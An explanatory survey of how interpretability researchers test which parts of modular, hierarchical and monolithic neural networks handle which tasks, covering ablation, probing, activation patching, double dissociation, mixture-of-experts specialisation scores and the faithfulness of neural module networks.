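# Interpreting how modular, hierarchical and monolithic learning systems divide tasks

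## What does it mean for part of a learner to handle a task?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what comes out of it. Some interpretability researchers study systems that can do several tasks, and try to work out which part of the system does which task. Some of these systems come in labelled parts, and the labels suggest what each part does, but others are one large network, so researchers have to look for any division of labour themselves.

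Nearly all the systems discussed here are neural networks. A network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer gives the output. The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by acting. It implements a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into what it does next, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the results. Training shifts the weights towards policies that collect more reward over time.

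Take an invented warehouse robot that has to drive to a shelf and sort the parcels there. Its builders have at least three options.

- **A mixture of experts** contains several parallel networks, the experts, and a router that decides which of them process each input. Each expert is a module: a part with its own parameters that researchers can treat as a unit. The router might learn to send images of corridors to one expert and images of parcels to another.
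- **A two-level reinforcement learner** has an upper level that sets a subgoal, such as "reach shelf 4", and a lower level that works the wheels until the robot gets there.
- **A single policy network** maps the camera image straight to motor commands. It has no declared modules or levels, which makes it a monolithic model, and people call it a black box for as long as its inner workings remain unexplained.

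The lower level of a two-level learner often consists of options, which are sub-policies with their own rules for starting and stopping. In *Modular Deep Learning*, Ruder, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2023) class both options and experts as modules, and note that an agent can run the same options in a different order when a new task has similar subgoals.

People use "modularity" to describe both structure and function, but a box in an engineer's diagram shows only structure. Structural modularity means dense connections within groups of units and sparse connections between them, which anyone with the weights can count. Functional modularity means that different parts can carry out, or lose, different functions independently. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found functional modularity much harder to characterise, and their small test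 networks could have considerable structural modularity with almost no functional specialisation.

A part does not have to be a set of neurons, either. Suppose one neuron in the robot's network holds the value a + b and another holds a − b, where a matters only for driving and b only for sorting. Damage to either neuron hurts both tasks. But the sum of the two neurons depends only on a, and their difference only on b, so the two tasks are still separate, along directions that do not line up with individual neurons. A set of such directions spans a subspace. Superposition is a more extreme form of sharing, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features share neurons and their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that both kinds of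 sharing leave open whether the computations are functionally separate. Answering that requires disrupting one computation and checking whether the other still works.

### Four claims and their tests

"This part handles driving" can mean that the part is active during driving, that it carries information about driving, that driving fails without it, or that it is sufficient by itself for driving. People conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

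Activity is the easiest to check. Researchers record a part's activations, or count how often the router picks an expert, and compare across tasks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) defines functional specialisation roughly this way, as a function that consistently recruits only one sub-component of a system. Brain scanning relies on similar comparisons. If region A is active in task X but not in task Y, and region B shows the reverse, the two regions have different functional properties, as Damasceno (2010) explains in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*. That conclusion is rightly modest, because a part can be active without contributing to the task. The robot's parcel expert might be active in every corridor only because the router has to send the images somewhere, while later layers make no use of its output.

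A probe tests what information a part carries. It is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a parcel is in view, from that part's activations alone. If the probe beats chance on fresh examples, the property can be extracted from those activations, but this does not show that the network uses it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) distinguishes between a variable that is linearly readable from a layer and a variable that the model needs.

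Béna and Goodman encountered a more serious version of this problem. They had trained two linked sub-networks on pairs of handwritten digits, one digit for each, and wanted to know how well each could recognise its own. So they froze a sub-network and retrained only its readout. Accuracy was excellent even when the frozen weights were random and untrained, because the sub-network's full state contained so much of the original image that the readout could recognise the digit by itself. Béna and Goodman avoided this by passing the state through a bottleneck of five neurons, which could carry the digit's identity but not much of the image.

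Researchers test whether a task fails without a part by ablation, which means removing the part or zeroing its activations. Part of a language model may encode which landmark a sentence names, what language the sentence is in and the fact that it is a statement about a place, and zeroing erases all of these at once. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend activation patching as a more selective method. It replaces an internal state with one recorded on another run. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one component's state with its saved Louvre state, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Most of what the component encodes is the same in both sentences,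 so a change in the answer suggests that it encodes the landmark. Patching also tends to keep the network closer than zeroing does to the states it reaches in ordinary use.

Both methods can understate what a part does. Some networks contain backup components that take over when the usual one is removed. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup restored about 70% of what was lost. With subspaces, the ablation can remove too little. *Refit the Probe* describes a check for this, which involves deleting the direction that the probe was using and then training a new probe. If the new probe still recovers the variable, the information was also encoded elsewhere, and the ablation disturbed only one format of it.

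The direct test of whether a part suffices is to switch off everything else. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, reports zeroing every component outside a chosen circuit and checking whether the remainder reproduced the behaviour. Researchers more often use a less disruptive test, a form of patching called denoising. They run the model on a corrupted input, insert one component's activations from a clean run, and check whether the right answer comes back. The reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, is called noising.

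If denoising one component restores a model's answer, that does not show the component can produce the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Restoring only the neuron's clean output brings "Prize" back, because that output already reflects the information the early component copied.

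Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If the robot needs both of two experts to read a barcode, corrupting either one breaks the task, and restoring only one after both are corrupted does not repair it. If either expert is enough on its own, corrupting one does no harm, and restoring one after both are corrupted repairs the task completely. In the second case, a researcher who ablates only one expert at a time will wrongly conclude that neither reads barcodes.

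### Double dissociation

Another weakness of ablation is that a task can depend on a part that isn't specific to it. Removing the layer that takes in the camera image, for example, would ruin both driving and sorting. To show that a part serves one task in particular, researchers compare how removing each of two parts affects two tasks. Here are invented accuracies for the robot.

| | Driving | Sorting |
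|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 95% | 92% |
| Module A removed | 40% | 90% |
| Module B removed | 93% | 35% |

Removing A lowers the driving score by 55 points and the sorting score by 2. Removing B lowers the driving score by 2 points and the sorting score by 57. This is a double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues describe as neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity.

If the 93 in the table were 30 instead, sorting would still survive the loss of A, leaving a single dissociation. That would not be enough to show that A is the driving module. The same results could arise if both tasks draw on the whole network, driving is more fragile than sorting, and losing B does more damage than losing A.

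Two injuries can produce opposite patterns even when both tasks depend on a single shared system. Suppose light damage leaves driving at 90% and sorting at 70%, while heavy damage leaves driving at 20% and sorting at 40%. A shared system would produce these figures if driving withstood light damage and then declined sharply, while sorting declined steadily. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, adopts a remedy from the psychologist Tim Shallice, which is to compare the two injuries on the same task. One injury must be worse for the first task and the other worse for the second. The robot's original table meets this condition, since driving scores 40 after one removal and 93 after the other, while sorting scores 90 and 35. The altered table fails because removing B is now worse for both tasks.

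A double dissociation is strong evidence for separate modules, but not proof. Two modules might both serve both tasks, with driving depending more on one and sorting more on the other. Partial damage to each could then still produce a double dissociation. Davies also repeats Shallice's example of two patients with blind spots in different places. Each sees where the other cannot, yet it would be odd to say neighbouring patches of the visual field belong to separate modules. Davies treats the step from double dissociation to modules as an inference to the best explanation, like those made elsewhere in science.

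Real results are also less clear-cut than invented ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the most important 0.1% of neurons with activations from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Neurons for language tasks were very selective, with drops of 20.4% within the domain and less than 0.5% outside it. Neurons for physical reasoning were less selective, with drops of 16.0% and 4.1%. For all four domains, accuracy fell more within the domain than outside it, which is a double dissociation in models with no built-in modules. But the physical reasoning neurons also affected other domains, so grading such cases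 requires a measure of specialisation.

### Where the ideas came from

The logic of ablation comes from the study of brain injuries. In the nineteenth century the physicians Marc Dax and Paul Broca connected trouble in producing language with damage to the left front of the brain. *Embodied Cognition*, a review of clinical neuropsychology, credits their work with consolidating the view that mental functions have locations. The psychologist Karl Lashley prominently doubted this view. His rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to one visual area, but they lost the habit of running a maze after injury to that area or any other of equal size. The robot's altered table shows much the same pattern. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber, with Lashley's results in mind, proposed double dissociation as the better test.

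Two patients with memory loss show how a double dissociation can change a theory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that long-term memory needed everything short-term memory needed and more. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. Davies reports that Shallice at first thought this was theoretically impossible. Together the two cases moved opinion towards a model with a separate route into long-term memory. Researchers later applied the method to machines. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* describes deliberate damage to small networks that had learned two tasks.

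Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave a more general account of parts and wholes in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). He describes a perfectly insulated building in which the walls between rooms insulate well and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room evens out within hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Its parts behave almost independently over short periods, and over long periods each part depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough once each room has evened out.

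Modules are worth looking for because a system that has them can be described briefly. Simon also warned that complex systems without modular structure may largely escape our understanding, so the world could look modular partly because the modular portions are the ones we see. The same worry applies to anyone who searches a neural network for parts.

The mixture of experts dates from 1991, and its inventors wanted a network that would find its own division of labour. One network that learns several subtasks tends to suffer interference, because changes that help one subtask spoil another. Earlier designs with several experts blended their outputs. For a desired output d, expert outputs oᵢ and shares pᵢ from the router (then called a gating network), the error was

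E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ‖².

Each expert then had to correct whatever the others left over, and many of them ended up working on every case. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, moved the sum outside:

E = Σᵢ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖².

Now each expert has to produce the whole answer. Whenever one does better than the weighted average on some case, training raises its share of that case, so experts compete and drift apart. (For the experiments they used a logarithmic variant, which speeds up the best-fitting expert early in training.)

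"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tests this approach on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, with each sound described by two frequencies. The vowels form two pairs, and the sounds overlap within each pair. Each expert network could draw only one straight boundary. At first all the experts moved toward the same compromise solution, but then they began to specialize. In one run, one expert handled the first pair while two others divided the second, fitting its slightly curved boundary with two straight pieces. Mixtures of four experts reached the same 90% test accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size, in about half as many passes through the data.

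In every run, all but two or three of the experts finished with a share of practically zero. This did no harm here, but in larger systems it can be part of a failure called collapse, in which some modules go unused while others take on several tasks. Because each sound was described by only two numbers, Jacobs and colleagues could plot the experts' boundaries and see which vowels each expert separated.

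## How is the match between modules and tasks measured?

Researchers count how often each module handles each task, because most data has too many dimensions to plot the experts' boundaries as Jacobs and colleagues did with vowels. They collect the results in an activation matrix, where each row is a rule (an operation the system has to learn) and each column is a module. The entry Aᵣₘ is the probability that the system uses module m when rule r applies. If the system blends its modules' outputs, the entry is module m's average share of the blend.

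Suppose a system has three modules and three rules that come up equally often. Rules 1 and 2 both use module 1, rule 3 uses module 3, and module 2 is idle.

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging each column gives each module's overall use, p(m), which is 2/3 for module 1, 0 for module 2 and 1/3 for module 3. This system has partly specialised, since rule 3 has a module to itself, and partly collapsed.

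Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, proposed five scores for cases like this, two for collapse and three for specialisation. Lower scores are better. R is the number of rules, which is also the number of modules.

### The five scores

Collapse-Avg adds up how far the underused modules fall short of an equal share:

C_A = R/(R − 1) · Σₘ max(0, 1/R − p(m)).

The factor in front makes the worst possible score 1. In the example only module 2 falls short, by 1/3, so the score is 3/2 × 1/3 = 0.5. Collapse-Worst depends only on the least-used module:

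C_W = 1 − R · minₘ p(m).

One idle module is enough to bring it to 1, which is the example's score.

Alignment compares the activation matrix with the permutation matrices. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and each column, so it describes a system in which every rule has its own module. Alignment is the distance from A to the nearest one:

s_d = min_P d(A, P).

The distance d is the normalised sum of the absolute differences between entries. In the example, moving rule 2 to module 2 gives the nearest permutation matrix and changes two entries by 1 each, for a total of 2. Two such matrices can differ by at most 6, so the distance as a fraction of that maximum is 1/3. With 32 rules there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ permutations, too many to try, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the nearest one quickly. It is a 1955 method for pairing the items of two lists to minimise a sum over the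 pairs.

The search over permutations is necessary because the numbering of modules is arbitrary. Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts*, proved a strong version of this for a setting where many users each train a model on their own mix of tasks. Without task labels, no method can tell which expert belongs to which task, even if it has recovered the experts perfectly, and no matter how much data or computation it uses.

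Inverse Mutual Information measures how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

S_IMI = 1 − (1/log R) · Σ p(m, r) log [p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r))].

The sum is the mutual information between modules and rules, and it reaches log R when the module always identifies the rule. In the example, module 3 is used only for rule 3, but module 1 is used for both of the other rules. The sum is therefore 2/3 × ln(3/2) + 1/3 × ln 3 ≈ 0.637, against a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.099, and the score is 1 − 0.637/1.099 ≈ 0.42.

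For Adaptation, the researchers change how often each rule comes up and check whether the use of the modules changes to match. They draw random rule frequencies p from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates proportions that sum to 1, and record the resulting module use q. Then they sort both lists from smallest to largest and compare them:

S_A = E [Σᵢ |p(r̂ᵢ) − q(m̂ᵢ)|].

If the example's three rules come up 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, its modules are used 80%, 0% and 20% of the time. Sorting both lists and adding the absolute differences gives |0.2 − 0| + |0.3 − 0.2| + |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.6. If every mix of rule frequencies is equally likely, this sum averages 1/3.

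The scores are easier to interpret next to those of other systems with three rules and three modules.

| | One module per rule | The example | Every rule spread evenly | Every rule to module 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse-Avg | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Collapse-Worst | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Inverse Mutual Information | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 0 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

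Alignment and Inverse Mutual Information do not distinguish an even spread from total collapse, because in both cases knowing which module is used gives no information about the rule. The collapse scores do distinguish them, but they give an even spread a perfect 0. A system therefore needs low scores of both kinds before we can say it has divided up the rules.

### Training on rules with known answers

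Mittal and colleagues applied the scores to synthetic data, so that they knew which rule had produced every example. In the simplest version, the network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names the rule. The right answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

with different multipliers α and β for each rule. In a second version the rules govern which items a network should look up in a sequence and how it should combine them. In a third they govern how a running state changes from one step to the next, and the rule can switch at every step.

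They compared four types of model with roughly equal numbers of parameters.

- **Monolithic** models are single networks that receive the numbers and the rule label.
- **Modular** models have one module per rule. Each module produces an answer and a confidence score, and the normalised scores set its share of the final blend.
- **Modular-op** models are the same except that the shares depend only on the rule label.
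- **GT-Modular** models (for "ground truth") have the right assignment wired in, so each rule always goes to its own module.

The study covered 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rules, five model sizes, and two kinds of target (the value of y or only its sign). Each setting used five random sets of rules, with five training runs on each set, for a total of about 20,000 models.

GT-Modular did best in 61.4% of the experiments, followed by Modular-op with 20.5%, Monolithic with 10.8% and Modular with 7.3%. Perfect specialisation helped most when there were many rules. When there were only a few, monolithic models did about as well and sometimes better. This is a result about training, because a large enough monolithic network can compute anything the other three can.

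Modular beat Monolithic in 59.6% of experiments, often by a small margin. The win rate varied considerably between settings. Modular won every time when the task was to predict the value of y from two numbers and the test inputs were more spread out than the training inputs.

Ordinary training did not find the perfect split. Modular and Modular-op models specialised more than a system that picks modules at random, but far less than GT-Modular, and they suffered from collapse, which random choice avoids. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. More surprisingly, Modular-op specialised only slightly better than Modular, even though its router receives only the rule label and could reproduce GT-Modular exactly by copying it. Distracting inputs therefore explain little of the failure, and the main difficulty is probably training the router and the modules at the same time.

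This finding may not apply more widely, because Mittal and colleagues used generic, untuned training settings and unlimited noise-free data, and blended the modules' answers. Better-tuned models, or ones that pick a single module for each input, might specialise more.

### When training finds the split

Collapse tends to reinforce itself, because a module that gets slightly more examples improves faster and the router then sends it even more. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, avoided this by alternating between two steps. They sampled several possible modules for an example and kept whichever fit it best, then held those assignments fixed while they updated the modules and the router many times.

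Kirsch and colleagues tested their system on two clouds of points. The right answer was a rotated copy of the point for one cloud and a stretched copy for the other. Given two modules, the system used a different one for each cloud, and the error fell to practically zero. They tracked the split with two entropies, which measure uncertainty. The uncertainty about which module a given input would use fell to about zero. The uncertainty over the whole batch settled near log 2, the value for two modules in equal use, whereas collapse onto one module would have made it low. These measures need no rule labels, so they are useful on real data, but any confident and even split would score equally well, and it was the near-zero error that showed this split was the right one.

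*Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) also alternates between assigning data to experts and training them. Some of the data points form a straight cloud and the rest form a ring. The researchers divided the points into 20 small clusters and trained two experts. After 20 rounds, one expert had all 13 clusters from the straight cloud and the other had all 7 from the ring.

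Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, that a mixture of experts can find a hidden split that a single network misses. Each cluster in their data has its own function plus a shared function, which is scaled by a different multiplier in each cluster, and the multipliers sum to zero. When a single network trains on all the data, the clusters pull it in opposite directions, so in the cases they construct it never learns the shared function.

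The mixture succeeds because it trains in stages. The experts train first, and small random differences at the start make each one improve faster on a particular cluster. The router then learns from those differences. After that, the experts start again from scratch, receiving only the data meant for them. If the router starts learning too early, the experts are still too similar for it to learn from. In the accompanying experiment, the experts trained for 3.5 million steps before the router began.

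All three experiments had only two components to separate, the easy end of Mittal and colleagues' range. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used 50 tasks in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*. Each task was a type of fact, with sentence templates and 200 pairs of names to fill them. They proved that a one-layer model can store such facts with a separate expert for each task, so a perfect split is possible, but training on the ordinary objective did not produce it. The routing was diffuse with or without a load-balancing term, which rewards even use of the experts. Most tasks settled on one expert each only when they trained the router directly on task labels.

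This supports the earlier finding that ordinary training fails to find the split. It gives less support to the idea that a clean split improves performance. Accuracy was similar under all three objectives, though label-trained routing did slightly better when there were more experts. Some of these models had fewer experts than tasks (7 experts for 20 tasks in one case), so some tasks had to share an expert.

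### What the scores assume

The collapse scores and Inverse Mutual Information assume that all rules are equally common. If one rule covers 90% of the data, a second covers the other 10%, and each has its own module, specialisation is perfect, but both collapse scores are 0.8 and Inverse Mutual Information is 0.53. Alignment is still correctly 0, because it is calculated separately for each rule. Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the rules, instead of by log R, would correct Inverse Mutual Information.

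The same assumption can do harm in training. Salehi and colleagues proved that forcing equal average use of the experts is incompatible with exact specialisation when some tasks are more common than others. Load balancing prevents collapse, but on uneven data it also pushes the router away from exact specialisation. This matters for mixture-of-experts language models, many of which are trained with a load-balancing term.

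Alignment also assumes that there are as many modules as rules. Kawata and colleagues used eight experts for two clusters, because their proof requires more experts than clusters to make it likely that every cluster attracts at least one. Alignment is undefined in this case, since no permutation matrix has two rows and eight columns. Mutual information still works. If four experts serve only the first cluster and the other four serve only the second, the choice of expert identifies the cluster. The right number of experts may not be obvious even on synthetic data. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) describes a method that adds experts as needed during training. On text generated from five underlying concepts, the method ended up with an average of 12.4 experts.

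The known rules may also be the wrong units. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on five rules for pairs of binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The last can be computed as a² + ab, or by adding a and b and then multiplying by a. A network could sensibly reuse parts of the other rules to compute it, but would then get a lower score on a measure based on one module per rule.

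The doubt is greater with natural data. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares the experts' division of the data with human class labels. A simple classifier given the network's internal representations predicted the expert with 93.4% accuracy and the human label with 85.1%. Routing without labels also gave better results than routing by label. The accuracy gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a router that uses those same representations would make choices that are easy to predict from them. Still, it is a reason not to treat every departure from human categories as a failure to specialise.

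The most important assumption for interpretability is that use indicates function. All five scores are calculated from how often the system uses each module, and none requires removing a module to see how performance changes. Suppose two modules have equal shares of a blend, but one outputs twice the right answer and the other outputs zero. The blend is correct and the matrix shows equal use, even though the second module contributes nothing.

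Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, found this gap in practice. They divided a layer of an image classifier into modules and rewarded the network for choosing a module confidently for each image and for using the modules evenly overall. In one version, only the chosen module was active during training. Images from related classes went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's. In a control version, all the modules stayed active during training. Their activity still tracked the image classes, but they relied on one another and did not work well alone. Both versions would therefore count as specialised under a score based on use.

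One remedy is to measure damage as well. *CORTEX* (2026) does this for language models by pairing the mutual information between modules and knowledge domains with a "selective lesion score", which is high when disabling a module hurts performance in one domain more than in the others.

Shi and colleagues tested the reverse, whether a part is enough by itself. Their networks had no declared modules, so the team silenced each weight in turn and recorded how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept the weights that mattered most, at most about a quarter, and silenced the rest. The remaining network stayed fairly accurate on its own rule and got worse on the others. When training included no penalty on the size of the weights, the selected quarter only partly preserved accuracy on its rule. When training included a strong penalty that drove many weights to zero, a much smaller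 selection came close to the full network's accuracy.

When the rules are known exactly, researchers can also compare what a module computes with what it should compute. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) does this for a bell-shaped function of two inputs, which can be built from one quadratic function of each input. The trained modules' outputs matched those quadratics, apart from a scaling factor and an added constant.

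## Does a module do the job its position or name suggests?

Most systems have no known formula to check a module against, so people tend to judge it by its connections or by the name its designer gave it. Researchers have tested both habits, and neither is very reliable.

### Two sub-networks that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman linked two recurrent sub-networks, which updated their own state over several time steps. Each received only one of two handwritten digits, so its obvious job was to recognise that digit. The right answer was one of the digits if they had the same parity (both odd or both even), and the other digit if they didn't. Each sub-network therefore needed only one bit from its partner, the parity of the partner's digit.

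Neurons had dense connections within each sub-network, and a fraction p of the possible connections ran between the two. Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with the Q score, which is standard in network science. Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that would lie there if the wiring were random and every neuron kept its number of connections. With n neurons on each side, there are 2n² connections inside the sub-networks and 2pn² between them, so a share of 1/(1 + p) lies inside. Random wiring would put half of them there, which gives

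Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p).

With two equal modules, Q can't exceed 0.5. Here are some values for sub-networks of 25 neurons.

| Fraction p | Cross-connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.176 | about 110 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | about 63 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |

Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation in three ways. They retrained a readout through the five-neuron bottleneck, once for each digit. They used weight masks to identify the weights that recognising a digit depends on, then checked which sub-network those weights were in. They also used a correlation, because a sub-network that specialises in one digit should stay in a similar state when that digit stays the same and the other changes.

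The score is based on the difference between a retrained readout's accuracy on the two digits, after rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. Suppose a readout recognises its sub-network's own digit 91% of the time and the partner's digit 28% of the time, when chance is 10%. The rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.2, a difference of 0.7. If the partner shows the reverse pattern, the whole network scores 0.7. If both sub-networks do better on the same digit by the same amount, the network scores 0.

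The retraining and correlation scores rose only when Q was above 0.49, which means that fewer than about 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. The weight-mask score started to rise at a lower Q, around 0.4. At Q = 0.35, where 85% of all connections lie inside the sub-networks, the sub-networks could have almost no specialisation.

Part of the problem is that Q barely changes in the range that matters. Cutting the cross-connections from 63 to 6 raises Q by only 0.08. A few connections can also carry far more than the one bit the task requires, because each transmits a number, rather than a yes or no, at every time step.

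Rossigneux and Haroun make the related point that forcing a network's weights into separate clusters during training can lower accuracy without giving the modules any meaningful role in the task.

### Scarce resources and changing roles

In 2025 Béna and Goodman published an expanded version, retitled *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They replaced weight masks with ablation, and all three measures still showed only weak specialisation at Q values just above 0.4. They also looked for conditions that make sub-networks specialise.

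Specialisation depended most dependably on a scarcity of connections or neurons. When each sub-network saw only its own digit, what mattered most was how few cross-connections there were. When both sub-networks saw both digits, it was mainly how few neurons they had, and they began to divide the work at about the size where neither could recognise both digits by itself. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, since recognising one then reveals a lot about the other. It was stronger when the inputs were letters from two separate sets.

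It can be hard to say what a module's job is. In one arrangement, Béna and Goodman gave each sub-network its own output and used the answer from the more confident one. Often one sub-network made most of the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding sub-network needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialisation. But deciding and supplying context are different jobs, and Béna and Goodman concede that this division could count as specialisation that their measures don't detect.

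Roles also changed over time. When the image was constant, densely linked sub-networks lost much of their specialisation as soon as they started to communicate, after which it remained stable. When the images were noisy, so that every time step brought new information, specialisation kept falling. When the two digits appeared at different times, the sub-network whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the one already visible. A researcher could therefore label the same module differently depending on when they measured it.

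A task with two separate parts doesn't guarantee two separate modules. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports that recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two independent channels mixed the channels unless training also reduced the information shared between two groups of neurons. When it did, functional specialisation appeared before structural specialisation.

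### Modules named after their jobs

A module's name does not constrain what it learns, unlike its wiring, which at least limits the information that reaches it. This matters for neural module networks, which turn a question into a program made of named, trainable parts. For "How many black dogs are there?" the program is count(filter[black](find[dogs])). An object detector first proposes boxes around things in the image. The find module gives each box a probability of containing a dog, filter picks out the black dogs, and count turns the remaining probabilities into a number. Training usually corrects only the final answer.

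Suppose the image contains three dogs, two of them black. If find selects only the two black ones and filter passes them on unchanged, the answer is still 2. Training does not push the modules to change this, but anyone reading the program would think that find had located all three dogs.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, call a system module-wise faithful if every module's output is what a person would expect from it. They compared module outputs with human annotations on two datasets. In NLVR2, the system judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should select. In DROP, the system answers questions about a passage of text. For 215 questions, annotators marked the words that each module should select. Both tests used correct programs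 supplied by the team, so a bad score could not come from translating the sentence or question into the wrong program.

For images in NLVR2, the faithfulness score was F1, which is high only if a module selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The best possible score was 0.89 because the detector misses some objects.

| Visual model | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
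| Count module that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module that also handles overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Overlaps handled, decontextualised words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Overlaps handled, supervised find and filter | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Overlaps handled, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first model was nearly as accurate as a comparable model without modules, which scored 71.7%, but its modules mostly did not do their jobs. In one example, the model correctly counted three objects even though its find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

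The flexible count module had access to the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could do the work of the find and filter modules. Subramanian and colleagues tested replacements without access to the visual features. The simplest adds up the probabilities and has no parameters to train. It can only be right if the earlier modules are right, but it counts an object twice when two boxes overlap, and it counts twenty boxes with a 5% probability each as one object. A better replacement, with fewer than 300 parameters, learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes. It recovered some of the lost accuracy and was just as faithful.

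Another remedy was to supervise the modules' intermediate outputs. Before the main training, the find and filter modules were trained on questions from a different dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", with the correct boxes labelled.

A module can also get information meant for another module in a less obvious way, through its word representations. Language encoders mix information from the whole sentence into the representation of each word, so "car" in "red car" may already carry the colour. The find module can then select only red cars, which makes the filter module redundant. To prevent this, the team decontextualised the words, blanking out those that a module wasn't supposed to use and then encoding the rest. In one image full of llamas, find[llamas] had selected none of them, probably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was selecting only llamas that were eating.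 With decontextualised words, it found them.

Together the remedies raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The new faithfulness score is still only about half of the maximum, and the improvement was uneven across modules. The score for find rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while the score for relocate, which often deals with small things such as tongues and spots, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Small objects are harder to annotate, which may explain some of the difference.

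For text, the faithfulness score measures how little probability a module puts on the right words, so lower is better.

| Text model | Answer score (F1) | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision of module outputs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Supervised, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

Directly supervising only the modules that find numbers and dates made other modules more faithful too, and in this case did not reduce accuracy. Removing the sorting and comparison modules undid some of the gain, because other modules then had to do that work. For example, to find the longest touchdown, the full program finds every touchdown and then takes the maximum. Without the second step, the find module has to select the longest one itself.

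A module that can do everything causes similar harm. In models trained without example programs, removing a module that answered directly from the text improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better), but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

More faithful modules don't always generalise better. On DROP, when a model was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than", supervising its modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, there was no such benefit in three experiments with new kinds of program, and the least faithful model tended to generalise best.

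### Right answers from wrong concepts

More recent work calls a similar failure a reasoning shortcut. It arises in neurosymbolic systems, in which a trained network recognises concepts and fixed rules turn them into an answer. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) gives the example of a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Both mean "stop", so the model still predicts the right action.

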